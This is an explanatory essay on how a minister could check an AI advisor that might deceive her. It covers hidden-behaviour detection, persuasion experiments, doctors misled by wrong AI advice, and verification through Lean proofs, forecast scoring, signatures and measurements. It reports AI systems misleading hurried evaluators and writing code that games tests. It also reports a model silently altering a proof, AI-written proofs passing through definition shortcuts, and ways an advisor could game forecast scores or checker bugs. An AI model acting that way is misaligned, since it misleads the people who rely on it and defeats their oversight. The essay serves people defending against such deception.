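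*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that users can switch on to report what the main one is hiding. It detected planted bad habits in an Anthropic test model with 96% accuracy, though according to the paper the persona relies partly on shortcuts in its training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a larger test set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours. Researchers can check a method's results in such tests because they know what they hid, but a minister has no comparable list of what her advisor might be concealing.

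The Alignment Research Center now tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of training a reporter to describe them. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this approach to the vault, aiming to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay from those where it expects someone to tamper with the cameras. In principle, someone who knew why a system's answers were accurate in training could predict when they would stop being accurate. For instance, the system might tell the truth only when it appears to be in training.

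*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and the chance that the centre achieves its most ambitious goals by then at about 10%. The centre's plan works only if finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which the post rates as less likely than not. The work is still far from any system that could advise a minister. The centre has launched a contest in which entrants estimate the behaviour of simple, untrained networks with random weights.

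## What do experiments show about informed people facing AI persuaders?

The guarantee that advice cannot hurt on average assumes that the decision-maker weighs what she hears correctly. Experiments with people test that assumption, but many of them measure opinions, and a change of opinion doesn't show whether a person's own knowledge protected her. Someone who supports a policy more strongly after reading ten facts about it may have been misled or may have learned something. Quiz questions and medical cases have right answers, so experiments that use them can show whether people ended up better or worse off than they would have been alone.

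### Opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points agreement shifted compared with that group.

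| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Lead of the AI systems over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the average for the AI systems.

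In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The gap between them and the AI systems in that experiment was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 for the same comparison in the first experiment.

The AI systems lost their lead only when the researchers limited the length and speed of their messages. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while an AI system produced 294 words in under a second. When held to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

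Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead came from how much information the AI systems gave. At full speed, the systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and under the limits they made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limits changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. A minister could impose similar limits by limiting advice to one short page, but an honest system would then have less room to tell her what she needs to know.

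The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Some AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Participants hardly noticed these differences in accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. In the earlier experiments with 76,977 British adults, the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

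These experiments can't show whether anyone reached the wrong opinion, but they suggest that people's general knowledge filtered out few false statements. Knowing more about the issue helped somewhat. The AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure how much knowledge reduced the total persuasive effect.

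The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI system increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Most of the change in opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI systems nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. This fading matters for election campaigns, but it doesn't help a minister who must decide within the hour.

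### Questions with right answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the minister's problem. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz-takers knew only that the persuader's input might or might not be helpful.

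A quiz-taker's own knowledge is a private signal here, since the persuader can neither see nor change it. A follow-up study repeated the test with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last column averages the two before it, which gives the score of someone whose advisor argues for the wrong answer half the time.

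| Persuader | Alone | Persuader argues for right answer | Persuader argues for wrong answer | Average with persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

When a coin toss decides which side the advisor takes, the side carries no information. A quiz-taker who ignored the advisor would have scored as well as she did alone, and one who could tell good arguments from bad would have scored higher. On average, people did exactly as well with human persuaders as they did alone. They did slightly worse with Claude, though chance could explain a gap that small, and almost five points worse with DeepSeek. Real people can therefore fall below their unaided payoff, which the judge and the depositor never did.

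The quiz-takers' own knowledge gave them some protection. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, they still chose the right one more often than not. But their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than that of people who took the quiz alone, a loss of more than a fifth of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. Paid human persuaders lowered accuracy by about half as much.

At these rates, Claude would have to argue for the right answer on about 55% of questions for people to break even, and DeepSeek on about 68%. The real break-even points could differ, because people would probably trust a more honest advisor more and so lose more when it misled them. Liu and colleagues also point out that people who already get 70% right have much more room to get worse than to improve.

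### Learning to distrust the advisor

Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on. At the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human persuader, and this lead shrank by about one point with each question. Nearly all the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start.

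Liu and colleagues counted a quiz-taker as having clearly seen through Claude when she stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. After this happened, people followed Claude on about 60% of questions, compared with about 73% otherwise. There was no such drop with human persuaders. People who see through an advisor once may be harder to persuade in general, which would exaggerate the effect, but that should have caused a drop with human persuaders too.

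So people can use their private information to test an advisor in practice, as in the arithmetic about the engineer. But this experiment made the test easy, because the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, including on questions where the quiz-taker was sure. A strategic advisor would tell the truth on those questions.

The experiments provide conflicting evidence about why AI systems persuade so well. In Liu and colleagues' data, words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for part of Claude's advantage over humans. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive. Learning to distrust a confident tone would therefore give a decision-maker little protection against the newer systems.

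### Judging an answer under handicaps

Two experiments from 2024 tested people who had to judge an AI system's answer without being able to check it fully. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. With no help, people were right 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time when they could question a single AI advisor that had read the story and argued for one of two answers, though it argued for the wrong one half the time. When two AI systems argued against each other, people were right 88% of the time.

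So an advisor that was wrong half the time raised accuracy by 18 points, whereas the quiz persuaders left it unchanged. The quotations probably explain much of the difference. Software checked every passage the advisor quoted and marked those that appeared in the story, so the advisor could choose its evidence but not invent it. Khan and colleagues say that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. The judges had also been trained and selected, unlike the quiz-takers.

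Even verified quotations can mislead by omission. When people chose the wrong answer in the single-advisor condition, the most common reason was that they had failed to get the advisor to produce the passages that counted against that answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same weakness in earlier experiments with human advisors, who caused many errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In tests with AI judges rather than people, Khan and colleagues found that making a single advisor more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy.

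Later work has not consistently reproduced the gain from a single advisor. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people were right 51% of the time before hearing one expert argue for one answer and 49% of the time afterwards. The set-up is harsher than most real advice because the advisor must defend whichever answer it is assigned. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for more structured ways of using an AI model over asking it questions freely. Its review of earlier work found no published test in which any such method beat letting human judges consult a leading model freely.

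In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage that would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but in one version of the experiment the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

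The error rate also rose when computing students judged programs, from 31.3% to 45.7%. The researchers had trained the model by rewarding it for passing two simple tests, and a student typically ran two or three simple tests on each program. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the students' tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the program that scored the answers had no access to the story. A model trained this way can learn which arguments sound good but has almost no chance to learn which answers are right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

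The researchers who repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment tested only one version of it and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval gives a system some incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes systems mislead people, but they still show how badly hurried people can judge answers designed to sound right.

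### Doctors who received wrong advice

The closest parallel to the minister is a professional who can assess the case herself and then gets advice from an AI system. Most of the studies here are of doctors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer in front of them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it 92% of the time if they thought no source supported the model's answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did.

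When the model was right, a supporting source raised the share of physicians who corrected their own mistake from 34% to 77%. But a supporting source also made wrong advice more convincing, and the physicians who had looked up the sources and found support were misled most often. A source can be genuine and agree with the answer but leave out what matters about the patient.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. The 35% rests on a small part of the 736 responses, because the model was usually right and so rarely gave a wrong answer to physicians who began with the right one. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been quicker to decide that its source supported it.

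Other studies find that wrong advice makes people less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with no AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations would help if they exposed bad reasoning, but clinicians may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the reasoning is good.

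These results seem to conflict with the finding that radiologists gave an honest AI's predictions about a quarter of the weight they deserved. The physicians may have found advice harder to dismiss because they saw a written answer with references, while the radiologists saw only a probability. The same person could also neglect good advice on routine cases and accept bad advice when it comes well supported.

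### Does experience help, or answering first?

Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience in a mammogram study. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of this kind of over-reliance. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

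| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison between right and wrong suggestions combines what the radiologists gained from good advice with what they lost from bad advice. The study began with ten correct suggestions, much as a hostile advisor might be honest at first. No radiologists were tested without that opening, so the study can't show how much it affected the results.

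Evidence on experience from 2025 and later is consistent with this, though less detailed. The review that describes the 223 professionals also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gain. AI advice seems to influence specialists less, whether it is right or wrong.

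That is little reassurance to the minister, who is not a dam specialist. Her engineer would be more likely to notice a wrong claim about seepage.

Many of the 46 physicians abandoned correct answers even though they had all committed to an answer before seeing the advice. This safeguard is often suggested because a written first answer makes any disagreement with the advisor visible. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared doctors who got the AI's opinion before forming their own with doctors who got it afterwards. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The advice in that trial was generally good, so the result leaves open whether answering first protects people from wrong advice.

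### From these participants to a minister

None of these experiments involved anyone deciding on behalf of a country or a large company. Quiz-takers could lose a small bonus, and donors could lose at most £1. People may think harder when lives depend on the answer, and a minister has staff who can look things up. But she may also be more tired and rushed than a volunteer, and have more reason to want a particular answer to be true.

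Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and Liu and colleagues used models from 2024, all of which newer models have long since surpassed. The radiologists in the mammogram study faced no real AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only on opinions and donations. A stronger model could probably make a better case for a wrong answer, so the losses in the quiz may understate what current systems can do. Better safety training might instead lead a model to refuse to argue for wrong answers, although Claude and DeepSeek both did so when the researchers asked.

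Most participants used the advisor only briefly. The quiz had ten questions and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas an official might consult the same system every day for years. She could learn where it tends to be wrong, as the quiz-takers began to do, or she could stop checking after a long run of good answers. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

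## Which kinds of ground truth stay hard to fake?

The researchers in the quiz experiments could count people's mistakes because they already had the answers. A minister usually has to look for *ground truth*, a fact that settles whether a claim was right without relying on the advisor's word. The kinds that are hardest to forge settle only a few of the claims she cares about, and other kinds arrive after she has had to decide. Even a genuine fact can mislead her if it answers a slightly different question from hers.

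### A proof that nobody has read

A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person has read. In Lean, a programming language for writing checkable proofs, a proof is code in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, one writes the number as 2k and its square as 4k², which equals 2 × 2k². The kernel checks that the definition of "even" allows the first step, that algebra allows the next, and that the result fits the definition. These checks don't require understanding why the proof works, so the kernel can check a proof with a million steps in the same way, though it takes longer.

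It doesn't matter how complicated or untrustworthy the system that found the proof is, because the kernel checks only the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), human reviewers then need to confirm only that the proof passed the check and that the formal statement is the intended one.

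On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

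About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, and worries about the results Lean hasn't checked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

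*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalising a paper in Lean. On the second day it found gaps that several AI reviews had missed, and it repaired them. But two branches of the main theorem in the Lean version still relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make, and nobody noticed until someone compared the Lean version with the paper.

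### What the kernel cannot check

Suppose the dam company proves in Lean that its software never allows an unsafe gate setting, but has defined "unsafe" so that no setting qualifies. Lean's kernel will accept the proof because it checks only what follows from the definition, not whether the definition is sensible. Faults like this are common when AI systems write the code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result.

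Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, all with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the system used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

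Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and is proved differently. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A minister who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean version, but someone must also check the written argument if she wants to apply its reasoning to another case.

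A correct proof also doesn't show that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found them in existing papers. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the owner didn't know of a solution.

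### Forging a checked proof

An advisor would have to exploit a bug in the checker to forge a checked proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, recommends extra steps when the proof's author may be trying to deceive. A tool called Comparator handles most of these steps, checking that the proof establishes the original statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it.

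In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make the kernel accept any statement, including false ones. A researcher had found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Comparator already protected against it. Comparator did not protect against the second, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The second bug was absent from nanoda, a separately written checker, but the researcher who discovered it showed that a single file could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. Using two checkers makes forgery harder, provided both are up to date.

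*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) reports that Lean accepted invalid AI-written proofs that summer, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It argues that the volume of AI proofs guarantees that most flaws will escape notice. This is overstated for flaws in the kernel, because anyone can easily recheck all the old proofs with a corrected kernel. The argument is stronger for faulty definitions, which people have to find by reading.

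Proofs settle claims about mathematics, software and designs. Given a description of the gates, a proof can show that the gate software never opens two at once, but it can't show that the real gates match the description.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Claims about the world can meet a different test if the advisor states a probability before anyone knows the outcome. The usual scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives the advisor a penalty of

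(p − x)²

where p is the probability it stated and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the system believes the true chance is q, its expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an AI advisor's forecasts are scored by squared error, its expected penalty is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the advisor can't change by what it reports. The second is the squared gap between the probability it reports and the one it believes, which is zero only when the two match. Suppose the advisor thinks a reservoir has a 20% chance of overflowing this month. If it reports 20%, its expected penalty is 0.16. If it reports 5% to keep people calm, the expected penalty rises to 0.1825.

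The difference is small, so the minister needs many forecasts to notice it. If she compared the advisor with a rival who honestly says 20% each time, she would need about 77 independent forecasts of this kind for a 95% chance that the rival has the better score. Scoring also works only if the advisor cares more about its score than about the outcome it wants.

Forging a good score requires altering the record of what the advisor forecast or of what happened. It is much easier to get a good score by choosing the questions, because an advisor that forecasts only near-certainties will score extremely well. The minister should therefore set the questions and count every refusal. Sutherland similarly asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve.

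Scoring the advisor's forecasts also does little to check what it said about options the minister turned down. Suppose one supplier has a 60% chance of delivering on time and another has an 80% chance, but the advisor prefers the first. It forecasts 60% for the first and 50% for the second. The minister chooses the first, the advisor's honest forecast earns a fair score, and nobody finds out that its forecast for the second was false. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). One remedy is to choose at random occasionally, which is hard to defend when the decision is about a national power grid.

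A public forecast can also change what happens. If the advisor gives a 90% chance of a fuel shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 90% after that forecast, but only 10% after a forecast of 10%. Both forecasts are accurate and both have an expected penalty of 0.09 under the scoring rule, so the advisor can make a shortage likely or unlikely without changing its expected score.

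AI systems have become good forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The institute extrapolated that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. The contest measures skill on questions that somebody else chose, mostly ones resolved within months, and it gives the systems no reason to mislead.

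When the outcome will come too late to help, the minister can still check whether the system's forecasts contradict each other. If it gives a 2% chance of a major blackout within five years and a 1% chance within ten, at least one figure is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. But a system that lies deliberately could pass this check by making its false forecasts consistent.

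### The decision-maker's own measurements

A measurement can settle a claim about the present in minutes. If the system says the water is two metres below the top of the dam, someone can check with a tape measure. To fake the reading, the advisor would have to reach the instrument, the person using it or the line that carries the reading, so the simplest instruments are often the safest. A sensor on the company's network is far easier to fake, as in the example of the vault. Slow changes take longer to measure. It may take weeks of readings to find out whether the seepage is getting worse, which is too long for a minister who has an hour.

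Genuine measurements can mislead if the advisor knows when and where people will take them. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments on two Volkswagen diesel cars that met the limits in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the laboratory test and run cleanly during it. The laboratory readings were accurate, and the researchers uncovered the problem only by measuring under conditions that the software didn't detect as a test.

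### Records from before the advisor was involved

The engineer's report is safer if the minister can prove that nobody has changed it since the engineer wrote it. A *hash function* turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the report produces a completely different fingerprint. If the engineer files the fingerprint with a notary or prints it in a newspaper, anyone can later confirm that the report hasn't changed. In the meantime, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a long report.

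To cheat, he would have to prepare two different reports with the same fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the best known method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly 11 trillion years. Older functions are weaker. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a former standard.

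A *digital signature* also links the report to a person. The engineer has a secret key and publishes a matching public one. His computer combines the secret key with the report's fingerprint to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the fingerprint. Nobody has proved that forging a signature is impossibly hard, and a highly capable advisor might discover a faster way to do it. Theft of the secret key is a more immediate risk.

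Signing a record and checking the signature take seconds, but someone has to sign or deposit the record before the advisor gets involved. A valid signature shows that whoever had the key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. The signer types the date in the document, so proof of the date has to come from the deposit. In September 2025 Nikon suspended a service that signed photographs in the camera, after a photographer got one of its cameras to put a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't taken. Likewise, if an AI assistant wrote the engineer's report, the engineer's signature covers any mistakes the assistant made.

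Someone can also deposit many sealed predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so anyone who deposits them all is certain to have one perfect forecast. A deposit is good evidence only if the minister knows how many others the same person made. First Proof, a set of ten research problems for AI systems, used sealed records more carefully. The mathematicians behind it encrypted their own solutions in advance and released them in February 2026. The leading models they tested confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

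### Meeting people and seeing places

A phone call used to be good evidence of who was speaking. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In another 2025 study, Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human, compared with 62% of real voices.

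By Bayes' rule, that difference barely helps the minister. If she starts at even odds that a caller is real and the voice sounds human to her, the probability that the caller is real rises only to 0.62/(0.62 + 0.58), or about 52%. Newer tools are presumably even harder to detect.

Video is not much more reliable. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers by Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people identified fakes correctly about 57% of the time for video and 56% across all media, which was not reliably better than guessing. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

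The minister can do much better by hanging up and calling the engineer back on a number she already has, or by agreeing on a password with him beforehand. Meeting him in person may take hours or days to arrange, but it is safer still, since an advisor would need an impostor who could fool someone who knows him. A meeting establishes who is speaking, but a sincere engineer may be repeating what the company's system told him, and a dishonest one is hard to detect. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of research on lie detection found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time.

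Seeing a place settles whether it exists and what condition its visible parts are in, but the hosts can prepare it beforehand. Before a Red Cross delegation visited the Theresienstadt ghetto in June 1944, the SS deported thousands of prisoners to make it less crowded and forced others to paint buildings and plant gardens. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote a favourable report. Hosts have less opportunity to stage what a visitor sees when the visit is unannounced or the visitor chooses which doors to open.

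### Choosing a grid-control supplier

Suppose a minister has six weeks to choose a supplier for the national power grid's control system. An AI advisor recommends a foreign company over a domestic one. The table lists the advisor's main claims and what she could find out before signing.

| Advisor's claim | Ground truth before the decision? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign bid is £200 million cheaper over ten years | Yes: the signed bids | Later price changes |
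| The software never sends conflicting commands | Partly: a machine-checked proof | Whether the statement is the right one and the delivered equipment matches it |
| It isolates a fault within a tenth of a second | Yes: a test with the ministry's own instruments | Faults that nobody tested |
| It has caused no major blackout in 12 countries over ten years | Mostly: the grid operators' own records | Causes that nobody traced |
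| The supplier will finish within 18 months | No: only its record on earlier contracts | This contract |
| The chance of a major blackout caused by the system is 0.1% a year | No | Nearly everything |
| The supplier's government would never order it to cut the power | No | Nearly everything |
| The saving is worth the risk | No: partly a value judgement | How much risk the public should bear |

The record in 12 countries is weak evidence for the 0.1% figure. It covers 120 years of grid operation in total, and if the true chance were 1% a year, ten times the advisor's figure, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing no such blackout in that time (0.99 to the power 120). To bring that chance down to 5%, she would need about 300 blackout-free years of operation, all under conditions like those her grid will face. A scored forecast wouldn't help before she signs, and testing it on one grid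 would take centuries.

The claim about the foreign government is even harder to check. A loyal supplier would have the same record as one that would obey an order to cut the power, until the order came. The minister can read the foreign country's laws to see whether its government could compel the company, but she can't learn from them whether it would do so in a crisis. If she meets the chief executive, she will know who made the promise, but the executive may not know what the government would do either.

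She can make the decision depend less on this claim. Suppose that a deliberate shutdown would cost £20 billion and that the domestic supplier carries no such risk. The £200 million saving is then worth taking only if the chance of a shutdown over the ten years is below 1%, and she has no good way to tell whether it is 0.1% or 5%. If spending £50 million on manual controls would limit the damage to £2 billion, the saving falls to £150 million, but the foreign supplier is the better choice as long as the chance is below 7.5%.

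When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, the electricity companies restored it within hours by sending staff to operate the switches by hand. Before signing, the minister could test her own manual controls by having engineers run one region for a day with all outside connections unplugged. She would still have to judge whether the chance of a shutdown was below 7.5%, based on little more than the advisor's word and her knowledge of the foreign government.
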